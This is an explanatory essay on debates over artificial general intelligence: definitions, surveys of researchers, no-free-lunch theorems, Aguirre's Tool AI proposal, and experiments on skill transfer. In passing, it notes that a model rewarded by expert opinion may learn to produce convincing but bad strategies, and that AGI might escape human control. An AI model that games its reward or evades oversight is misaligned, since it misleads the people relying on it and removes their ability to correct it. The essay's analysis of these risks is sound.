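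Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools. When the model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code, another program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then predicts what should come next, given that result. An agent can look up facts that were not in its training text, multiply huge numbers exactly, and detect that its program has crashed and try to repair it.

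So today's models have had more than one training task. According to the essay on prediction, enthusiasts who once said that scaling up prediction was enough to reach AGI have quietly moved on to scaling reinforcement learning. A more defensible claim is that prediction supplies most of the breadth, while the later stages make that breadth usable and greatly improve performance on some kinds of task.

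### Whether AGI arrived in 2023

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the day were already broad enough to count as AGI, and that later generations would recognise them as the first AGIs.

They describe five ways in which the models were general. Four are the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, such as images and sound. The fifth, which they think is especially important, is that a user can teach a model a new task in the prompt. For example, they invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate", and a model given the definition can look for more. They say that training a system on many tasks would still produce narrow AI, because engineers would have chosen the tasks.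 Learning from a prompt extends the range to any task someone can describe, which would take a model outside Goertzel's closed scope.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. Agüera y Arcas made a similar point in 2026, telling Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

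The comparison slightly overstates what the models can do. With a correct program and enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer will get the right answer to any calculation. A language model of 2023 would accept almost any request but gave wrong answers to many of them. Accepting requests this widely makes a model general only in Wang's undemanding sense, in which a system can *try* any problem.

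Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further, claiming that the models were competent at nearly any information task that people can do, can pose and answer in ordinary language, and can measure success at. These conditions leave out a lot of human work, such as calming a frightened patient. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that a model could pass a law or medical exam without being fit to practise, because its training often focused on the kinds of question in the exam. If so, it is hard to know how competent the models were at other information tasks.

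Marcus replied a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He recalled that Minsky had apparently once thought a summer would be enough to solve computer vision. Failed predictions like this are a reason for caution, but they don't show what the new models could do. Marcus's more specific objection is that robust AI needs symbol-manipulating machinery as well as neural networks.

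Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two versions of this objection. The first is that a system doesn't count as AGI unless it works in a certain way, however well it performs. They reject this, and they are right to if AGI is defined by abilities. The second is that a system without symbols won't perform well enough, and they say this should be tested. Resolving the disagreement then depends on the quality of the tests, and they accept that better ones are needed.

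### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

A chess engine also trains on one task, so anyone making this argument has to explain why predicting text should be different. Agüera y Arcas suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it leads to a much broader capacity. The phrase echoes a term in computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if an efficient way to solve it would also give an efficient way to solve all the others in the class.

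Whether the claim is true or informative depends on what "mastering" language means. If it includes answering correctly every question that people can ask, the claim is close to true by definition. If it only means writing fluently, the claim is false, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn readers not to mistake fluency for intelligence. A more interesting claim is that training a network on enough language also teaches it, in practice, to reason about most of the things people write about. We can find out whether that is true only by testing the networks.

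Musser raises the objection that language and reasoning are separate in people. Some people with brain damage can't speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. The human cases also aren't quite the right counterexample, because they show that reasoning can survive without language, whereas the claim is that a machine can't become very good at language without acquiring reasoning.

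A more serious worry is that text leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers assume their readers share. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence makes this point in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI (2025)), in a chapter on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems with bodies. According to the chapter, a system that only reads or watches also can't learn how to act, but a body isn't strictly necessary for learning what causes what. An agent can learn some of this by running programs, although it can't learn physical skills that way, such as how hard to grip an egg.

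### Training for each task and training to generalise

Richard Ngo, who considered GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence, distinguishes two ways of getting a machine to do many things. Developers can train it separately on each task, or train it on some tasks in a way that lets it handle very different ones. He doubts that training on each task separately would produce a good chief executive, because there have been too few chief executives to learn from and each one's decisions depend on the company, its rivals and the state of the world. A machine that ran a company well would probably have to reuse skills it had learned elsewhere, as people do.

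In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) asked Ngo what makes intelligence general. Ngo replied that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised rules of thumb, but one that faces many different environments, has little data or must act coherently for months needs some way to "get more out of less". Training on varied text encourages this because, as the egg story illustrates, a network can't memorise everything.

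Filan raised the common complaint that neural networks only recognise patterns, whereas AGI needs real reasoning. Ngo agreed that AGI needs reasoning, but he didn't think reasoning was fundamentally different from pattern recognition. He pointed out that mathematicians picture numbers as objects and scientists borrow metaphors from other fields, and he suggested that explicit reasoning may itself consist of recognising which steps are well justified. He was less sure how much structure engineers would have to build in, because it seemed hard for a network to learn by itself the kind of search through possible moves that game-playing programs use.

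Ngo's distinction is about how a system acquires its abilities, while "narrow" and "general" usually describe how wide those abilities are. Language models show why we need both distinctions. Their first training objective is as narrow as Deep Blue's, since it amounts to making one number smaller, but the resulting ability is wide because the training data is text, and people write about nearly everything. The same network trained to predict only chess moves would become a chess player, and if trained on random digits it would learn nothing useful.

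*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists what must be true for larger networks to keep improving. Lowering the loss must keep producing a better model of the data, and the data must be almost endlessly complex but still learnable. If the data are too simple, the network learns them completely, and making it larger no longer helps. Most narrow tasks eventually reach this limit, as spell checking would once a program made no errors.

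If this view is correct, narrow AI could lead to AGI in one sense, because work on a single, very unusual task could produce it. But the view gives no reason to expect AGI from work on spelling checkers or airplane autopilots.

### Data, learning on the job and checking

Some people who helped build language models think the models learn inefficiently. In 2023, Sutskever expected that developers would eventually run out of text. In November 2025, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

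A company can partly make up for this. It has to train a model only once and can then copy it as often as it likes, so training may be worth the cost even if a person would need a tiny fraction of the data. Reinforcement learning also lets a model generate new training data. But neither helps much where data is expensive to collect. Sutskever said OpenAI gave up robotics because even a hundred robots would have been a huge operation and still wouldn't have produced much data.

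More text may not help at all with some questions. The essay on prediction points out that many explanations can fit the same observations, so even a perfect reasoner might be unable to choose between them. Scientists do experiments for this reason, and a language model would need to do them too, or have somebody do them for it.

Another objection is that models learn little after their training ends. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions this among the gaps the AAAI report identifies, along with long-term planning and structured memory for events. An agent's notes can preserve facts, but skill is harder to write down. After a year at a law firm, a translator works faster and makes better choices, but she couldn't put everything she has learned in a file for her successor.

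Developers can retrain the model on records of its work, which is slower and clumsier than learning on the job. Sutskever told Patel that his new company's model would learn from deployment, so he evidently thinks the problem can be solved. His proposal still partly supports the objection, because it adds something that the usual training doesn't provide.

The limits on what can be checked are probably the hardest to overcome. Reinforcement learning can only improve what can be judged, according to the essay on prediction. A proof checker can check a proof in seconds, but a company may not know for ten years whether its strategy was good, and even then it won't know how the alternatives would have turned out. Developers can train a reward function on expert opinion instead, but the model may then learn to produce strategies that experts like, including bad ones that sound convincing.

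One reply is that reasoning skills learned in mathematics and programming will carry over to other work, which researchers can investigate with controlled experiments. Another is that systems with very strong skills in fields where answers can be checked will help people invent better ways of judging work in other fields. The essay seems right to call this a bet.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

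Critics often cite a survey that AAAI conducted for its report. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company, and roughly one in five were students. More than half were in North America. Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the 76% is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have been unusually interested in the subject.

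The wording also matters because "scaling up" means only doing more of the same, although "current AI approaches" includes more than language models. Somebody who expected AGI within five years, after one more new idea, could therefore have answered "very unlikely". The responses on reasoning suggest that many thought more symbolic techniques were needed, which work with explicit symbols and rules. Of those who answered, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

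News coverage presented the result as academics disagreeing with company bosses. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported it alongside a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that just scaling up language models wouldn't lead to human-level AI. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that companies had made big investments that had to pay off. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested, less cynically, that researchers who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies using them. If he is right, a survey of mostly academics would find more doubt than there is in the field as a whole.

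Since then, AI systems have improved at reasoning much faster than many sceptics expected, and they have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its Astra model, and Johnson reports that the four San Diego academics think it is already here. The AAAI report already discussed "large reasoning models", so reinforcement learning for reasoning was not a new idea, and developers have got a lot further with approaches the respondents already knew about.

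This doesn't refute the 76%, since people still disagree about whether any system is an AGI. Sutskever, once one of the best-known believers in scaling, now says that progress needs new research as well. There is also some support for the respondents who expected symbolic techniques to matter, because the proof checker that verifies an AI system's proof is a very traditional symbolic program. But the network finds the proof, which the evidence so far suggests is the harder part.

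## The view that general intelligence is the wrong goal

The views so far are about what would lead to AGI. Other people object to the goal itself, for reasons that often get mixed up. Some say general intelligence is a confused idea, some say pursuing it makes research worse, and some say AGI is feasible but too dangerous to build. The first and third objections are hard to combine, because anyone who wants governments to forbid AGI needs the idea to be clear enough to write into law.

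### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that even human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. Programs that play far better than Carlsen are no longer difficult to write, so the researchers conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as moving around and planning, and we don't notice what we can't do, such as finding our way by echoes as bats do.

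Carlsen's losses to computers, though, show only that people play chess less well than a machine can. Generality is about the range of things one can do, and people who are bad at chess can still learn bridge, plumbing and whatever game somebody invents next year.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn a wide range of things, but they object to calling this "general". They say that a definition of AGI that covers every computable task is not feasible, and that one that covers only human tasks contradicts itself because it isn't really general. This second objection treats "general" as meaning "universal", but the word can also describe something broad and limited, such as a general hospital, which doesn't treat every illness.

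They expect this reply, and answer that the name of a field's goal matters because researchers who think people are the model of generality may aim only to imitate people, and so neglect useful things that no person can do. This is a fair warning about definitions that treat human ability as the target, but it has less force against those that treat it as a minimum.

### What no-free-lunch theorems prove

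Their case against universal definitions relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which people often cite as proof that general intelligence is impossible. Suppose, for example, that there are four kinds of red mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, which makes 16 possible worlds. A forager learns that the first three kinds are poisonous. Only two worlds fit this, one where the fourth kind is poisonous and one where it is edible. If the two are equally likely, she will be right half the time whatever she guesses. Inferring from the first three kinds that the fourth is probably poisonous works no better than inferring that it is probably safe.

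David Wolpert proved in 1996 that this holds for any number of cases. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that if every possible way of sorting things into two classes is equally likely, every learning method classifies half of the unseen cases correctly on average.

The theorem is correct, but the real world doesn't satisfy its assumption that all 16 mushroom worlds are equally likely. If they were, studying mushrooms wouldn't help anyone predict the next one. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes this objection to people who use the theorem to argue that researchers should stick to specific domains. The theorem gives no reason to prefer specialists either, since under its assumption their experience wouldn't help them.

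Goldblum and colleagues measure how far real data is from random. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so data with a pattern has low complexity. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string, but real datasets compress much more than that. Goldblum and colleagues also took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, rearranged the numbers into pictures, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The pictures looked like nothing in nature, but the networks provably learned patterns that held for new data, which suggests that very different problems share some kinds of structure.

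A related theorem covers methods that search for the best solution to a problem, such as the highest point in a landscape. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when all such methods are equally good on average. For this to hold, a set of problems that includes a landscape with one smooth hill must also include every rearrangement of the same heights across the map, and all of these landscapes must be equally likely. Igel and Toussaint say that sets of problems found in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

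The theorems do show that learning needs assumptions. The forager must assume that mushrooms of the same colour tend to be alike. But one method can work with many sets of assumptions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that many standard algorithms take a model of the problem as an input, and that we can judge them by how well they do with whichever model they are given. A system can therefore be general over the problems that arise in the world, even though none can be general over all conceivable ones.

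Goldfeder and colleagues also give an argument for specialising that doesn't depend on the theorems. If a system with limited capacity uses some of it for folding laundry, it has less left for folding proteins. Their best example is AlphaFold, which works only on proteins. They concede that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks have something in common. AlphaFold also looks like an exception. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the systems best at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking.

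### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had already said on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence was "complete BS", because the term really refers to human intelligence, which is specialised. He said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied online that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

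Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, meaning idealised computers that can carry out any computation. With enough time, memory and data, such a system could learn anything computable.

This sets the standard for generality too low. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, given unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The difficulty is finding the right program with the time and data available. Goldfeder and colleagues make much the same reply, and add that, under real limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

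But that fraction is a poor measure too. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to answer "yes" or "no" to every combination of twenty yes-or-no facts. Nearly all of these are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so a person who could handle every problem anyone cared about would still score close to zero.

Hassabis had a better argument, which was that people invented chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range includes designing airliners, it is very wide. (They could answer that no single person designed the 747, and that it took centuries of accumulated knowledge.)

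LeCun and Hassabis were closer on the technology than this suggests. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, both said that existing language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. The Decoder later reported LeCun's view that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training, an ability many people would call general intelligence.

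### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, rather than by how many it can already do. They expect the fastest learners to use world models, which predict the results of actions, but a language model that learned quickly enough would also qualify.

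SAI seems much the same as AGI in Wang and Goertzel's sense, which is also about what a system could learn, except that SAI has to beat people. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to one by the AI researcher François Chollet and that they mainly object to his calling it general, so to that extent SAI differs from AGI only in name.

The new name does shift the emphasis, since an SAI needn't have all its skills at once. It could produce one specialist for proteins and another for laundry. But the system that produced these narrow specialists would itself be general, like Drexler's service for developing new services. So the slogan that AI must embrace specialisation applies to the specialists, and the hardest part of the proposal is still building a general learner.

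The measure of progress also needs more work. Suppose one system takes ten hours to learn any task, while another learns computer tasks in one hour and physical tasks in forty. If half of all tasks are physical, the first system is faster, averaging 10 hours per task against 20.5. If only one task in ten is physical, the second is faster, averaging 4.9 hours. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict SAI to tasks with "utility". The definition of utility can therefore decide which of two systems counts as more intelligent, but they leave it to others, saying that it makes little difference to their argument.

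### Whether a vague term is still useful

Other critics think the term "AGI" once made sense but is no longer useful. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every AI system was narrow, the differences between these ideas hardly mattered, because all of them lay in the same direction. By 2026 the best systems satisfied some definitions of AGI and fell well short of others. When two people discuss what will happen "when we get AGI", one may now mean a model that already exists and the other a machine that could run civilisation by itself.

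Toner recommends naming the event one expects to matter. Fully automated AI research might greatly speed up progress, for instance, while AI as adaptable as people might cause massive job losses. A machine that no longer needed people to supply its energy and chips would raise a different worry. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that AGI doesn't mark a sudden change in AI systems or their effects, so businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

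In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the term by comparing it to the destination of a road trip. People can know which way to drive even when the destination is vague. Someone who leaves New York for "the West Coast" can travel for days before it matters whether they meant Seattle or San Diego.

This is a good answer to the claim that a vague term must be meaningless, and Toner would accept it for most of the term's history. It works less well when the goal is close, as she thinks it is now. "AGI" may still be good enough for telling a student which research group works on broad abilities and which on fraud detection, but a contract or a law needs something more exact.

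### Whether the goal harms research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors argue that making AGI the field's guiding aim worsens six existing problems, which they call traps. Two of these are about how researchers choose goals. Sharing a word gives people the false impression that they agree, and luck or money can then make a goal popular even if it has little scientific or social merit. As an example of commercial influence, they cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

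Vague goals also lead to bad experiments. If a researcher says a model has "imagination" because it can link objects to their visual context, it is unclear what result would disprove the claim. The paper calls the habit of using a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for "generality debt". A hospital can test a fracture-detection program on X-rays of patients whose diagnoses it already knows. But if the developer says the program can do anything, nobody knows which tests would be enough.

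The other traps are political. Choosing which abilities count as intelligence means judging what is valuable, even when researchers present the choice as technical. Because work on AGI needs enormous computing power, a few companies make these judgements, with little input from other disciplines or the people the technology will affect.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them. In practice, this could mean spreading computing power over a wider range of projects. If the field still wants one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

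That alternative is at least as vague as AGI. The critics can reply that we have established ways of testing whether a tool helps patients or students, and that they would prefer many specific goals anyway. A bigger difficulty is that they don't measure how much of the harm comes from pursuing AGI. Researchers also chased high scores on popular tests when those tests were for narrow tasks. One of the critics' own examples is the decades when the field neglected neural networks while industry invested in expert systems. Those were specialised programs with clear commercial uses, so a field can also waste years on narrow goals.

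They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. But people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word has attracted too much hype for a careful definition to help. The argument about uniting the field is stronger, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on what AGI meant.

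### Building tools instead of AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks AGI is quite possible but dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects it to concentrate power, make many workers unnecessary, increase the risk of war and eventually escape human control. He wants governments to prevent it, at least until somebody can show how to build it safely.

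Aguirre defines full AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which governments could enforce through the few companies that make the chips. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of other systems would usually be liable only if they were at fault.

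| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Liability under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant with limited abilities | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Ordinary, plus existing regulation |
| Expert system that answers questions but can't act | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict, and in some cases criminal |

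Aguirre would allow general systems as part of what he calls "Tool AI", as long as they are weak or passive enough for people to control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI. Physicists don't need an artificial physicist, because they can do the physics themselves with better tools. AlphaFold, one of the most useful systems in science, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

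He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that if we wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still benefit, whereas a disaster might be permanent. "Almost everyone" leaves out the people who die of those diseases in the meantime. Whether waiting is worth it depends on how long the wait would be and how likely a disaster is, and people disagree enormously about that likelihood.

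The limits on computing power would also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate applied to the most capable systems, after five years a developer could stay under a fixed limit and build a system that would originally have needed about 98 times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or instead regulate what systems can do.

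### Whether strong tools can stay narrow

Aguirre's proposal depends on developers being able to increase one of the three properties without the others, which he concedes is difficult. It may be easy to make an extremely capable general system autonomous, as developers do with language models by connecting them to tools. It is also hard to keep a system narrow. A self-driving car needs a lot of knowledge about the world to be reliable enough for public roads, even though driving sounds like a narrow task.

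Michaud and colleagues tested this problem in a very simple setting. They trained small neural networks to determine whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a 64-bit string was odd or even. Four easy tasks used four positions each, and a hard task used all sixteen. Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, while none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone did, even after two billion examples.

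Their explanation is that a network with broad training can first solve the four easy tasks and then combine their answers, so it never has to learn a rule about sixteen bits from scratch. In such a case, narrow training doesn't produce a strong narrow system. But they call the task "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train self-driving cars without a huge collection of text. The experiment doesn't show how often a narrow skill requires broad training.

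Developers might instead train a general model and remove what they don't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this with a small language model, cutting out parts and then training the rest on Python code. This took less data than training a new network of the same size. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model's skill at Python isn't confined to one part of the network. They didn't check which other skills survived. In their networks for counting bits, an unwanted skill often came back after a little retraining, unless they had first trained the network in a way that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer parts.

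Even if this method works well, somebody has to build the general model first, so a strict ban on general systems could prevent some of the best narrow tools. Aguirre's version avoids this by allowing general models below a certain level. He expects developers to use perhaps half of a limited computing budget for broad training and the rest for a few specialities.

Aguirre, citing Drexler, also wants to combine tools into larger systems, and he accepts that the result could be both highly general and highly capable. Like the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, such a system might be an AGI under any definition based only on what a system can do. Its safety would depend on control rather than narrowness, because Aguirre would rely on people to supervise the important decisions and on mathematical proofs that, for example, a human can always shut the system down.

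How narrow the individual tools can be depends on what makes today's models general. Michaud and colleagues say that if a model's generality comes from many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the few that a job requires. If the generality comes from a single way of reasoning applied to everything, it may be very hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

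## Whether skill learned on one task carries over to others

The views above differ on whether a system that gets better at one task also gets better at others. If skill usually carries over, work on narrow problems could gradually build general ability, but if it rarely does, researchers have to add each ability separately or find a kind of training that produces many at once.

If a program that has mastered Go then learns chess in half the time an untrained copy needs, that is transfer. Engineers who use the Go player's training software to train a new chess player from scratch are only reusing a method.

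### One method, a new player for each game

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the best-known case of a method that became more general. With each version, people supplied less.

| Program | What people still supplied | Games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Records of human games, the rules, the symmetry of the board | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules, the symmetry of the board | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules | Go, chess, shogi |
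| MuZero (2019) | The possible actions and the score | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games |

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found good rules of thumb for playing Go, so AlphaGo had to learn from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. It still used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which gave it eight training positions for every one it played. This trick doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the trick and used almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go.

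AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure uses these to explore promising lines of play and arrives at its own move probabilities, π. When the game ends with the result z, training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

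The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third, weighted by a constant c, keeps the internal numbers small. The formula works for any game that ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. It lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. It also won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, so removing the Go-specific help did not make it worse at Go.

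*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which, unlike AlphaZero, isn't given the rules and has to learn what its moves lead to. To plan, it predicts only the immediate reward, the move to play and the likely final outcome, rather than the whole next screen. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set records for average performance on the Atari games.

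Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random network weights, and MuZero also learned each game from scratch. These experiments can't show whether training on Go helps with chess. Testing that would require starting the chess training from the finished Go network and comparing the result with a random start. The experiments did show that one learning method can master many games, provided that the games have exact scores and the program can practice as much as it needs to.

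### One network for many tasks

In 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could perform 604 tasks with the same weights, including playing Atari games, labeling images, chatting and operating a robot. In *Closer to AGI?*, Loukides (2022) reports that Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, thought such systems now needed only greater scale to reach AGI. But Loukides notes that Gato generally did worse than models built for a single task.

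One network can learn hundreds of skills without any of them helping the others, just as someone can know how to swim and how to spell. To detect transfer, researchers have to compare a network trained on all the tasks with one trained on a single task.

In 2023, robotics laboratories pooled their recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a project called Open X-Embodiment. On robots with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the methods the laboratories had developed for those robots. This is good evidence of transfer between machines with different bodies. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, though, the same model did no better than one trained only on that laboratory's recordings, and only a much larger network benefited from the pool. The larger network also learned skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings.

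DeepMind has since reported stronger results of this kind. With Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, a humanoid robot could do tasks that DeepMind had taught only to a two-armed robot. Its game-playing agent SIMA 2, from November 2025, could play some video games it had never practiced. However, DeepMind built SIMA 2 on its language model Gemini, so it is hard to know how much of this ability came from playing other games and how much came from the writing about games that Gemini was trained on.

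### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Developers train language models heavily on mathematics because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training makes the models better at anything else. They tested more than 20 models and found that, for most of those that were good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects.

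These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating worked solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. The fine-tuned copy in the table imitated solutions with long passages of reasoning.

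| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

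Both copies became much better at competition mathematics. But the fine-tuned copy got worse at programming and scored 27 points lower on following instructions, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test.

Huan and colleagues summarise this with a transferability index. For each test, they divide the gain by the original score. They average these relative gains within a group of tests and express the average as a percentage of the relative gain in mathematics. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scores about 80 on other kinds of reasoning and 29 on tests that need little reasoning.

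The transfer was narrower than these figures suggest. The planning test, where the model started at 10.7%, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain in other reasoning, and the conversation test, where it started at 10.0%, accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gain on tests with little reasoning. The original model had not yet been trained to answer questions, so some of these jumps may come from learning to give a usable answer at all. The gains in medicine and in following instructions were under three points. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics kept a model's other skills in better balance than fine-tuning did, but improved them only a little.

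Fine-tuning probably does more damage because it makes a model imitate someone else's writing, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives. One test prompt asked for a resignation email. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply compared with the original model, while fine-tuning changed 158. Many of those 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in a resignation email.

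### Why the results differ between models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with the same mathematics problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma. Reinforcement learning made both models better at mathematics, but on many other tests Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at everything else. The broad gains that Huan and colleagues found therefore depended partly on the use of Qwen.

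To explain this, Cheng and colleagues divide solving a problem into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training on mathematics makes the model favour a certain set of strategies, S. On a new task, only some set M of strategies works. If π₀ is the probability the original model gave to each strategy, then after enough training the chance of choosing one that works is

π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Suppose that on scheduling problems a model tries every possibility 50% of the time, works backwards from the deadline 30% of the time and guesses 20% of the time, and that only working backwards succeeds. If mathematics training favours both systematic strategies, the model stops guessing and its success rate at scheduling rises from 30% to 37.5% (30/80), even though it hasn't practised scheduling. If the training favours only trying every possibility, the model stops working backwards and its success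 rate falls to zero. The same training can also help one model and harm another that started with different habits.

Real training doesn't reach this limit, but the evidence fits the general idea. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training, and found that the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies weren't necessarily new to the model, because they might have turned up in a larger sample of the original model's answers.

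How much skill carries over depends on the subject as well as the model. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. One subject was logic, with problems about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

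| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
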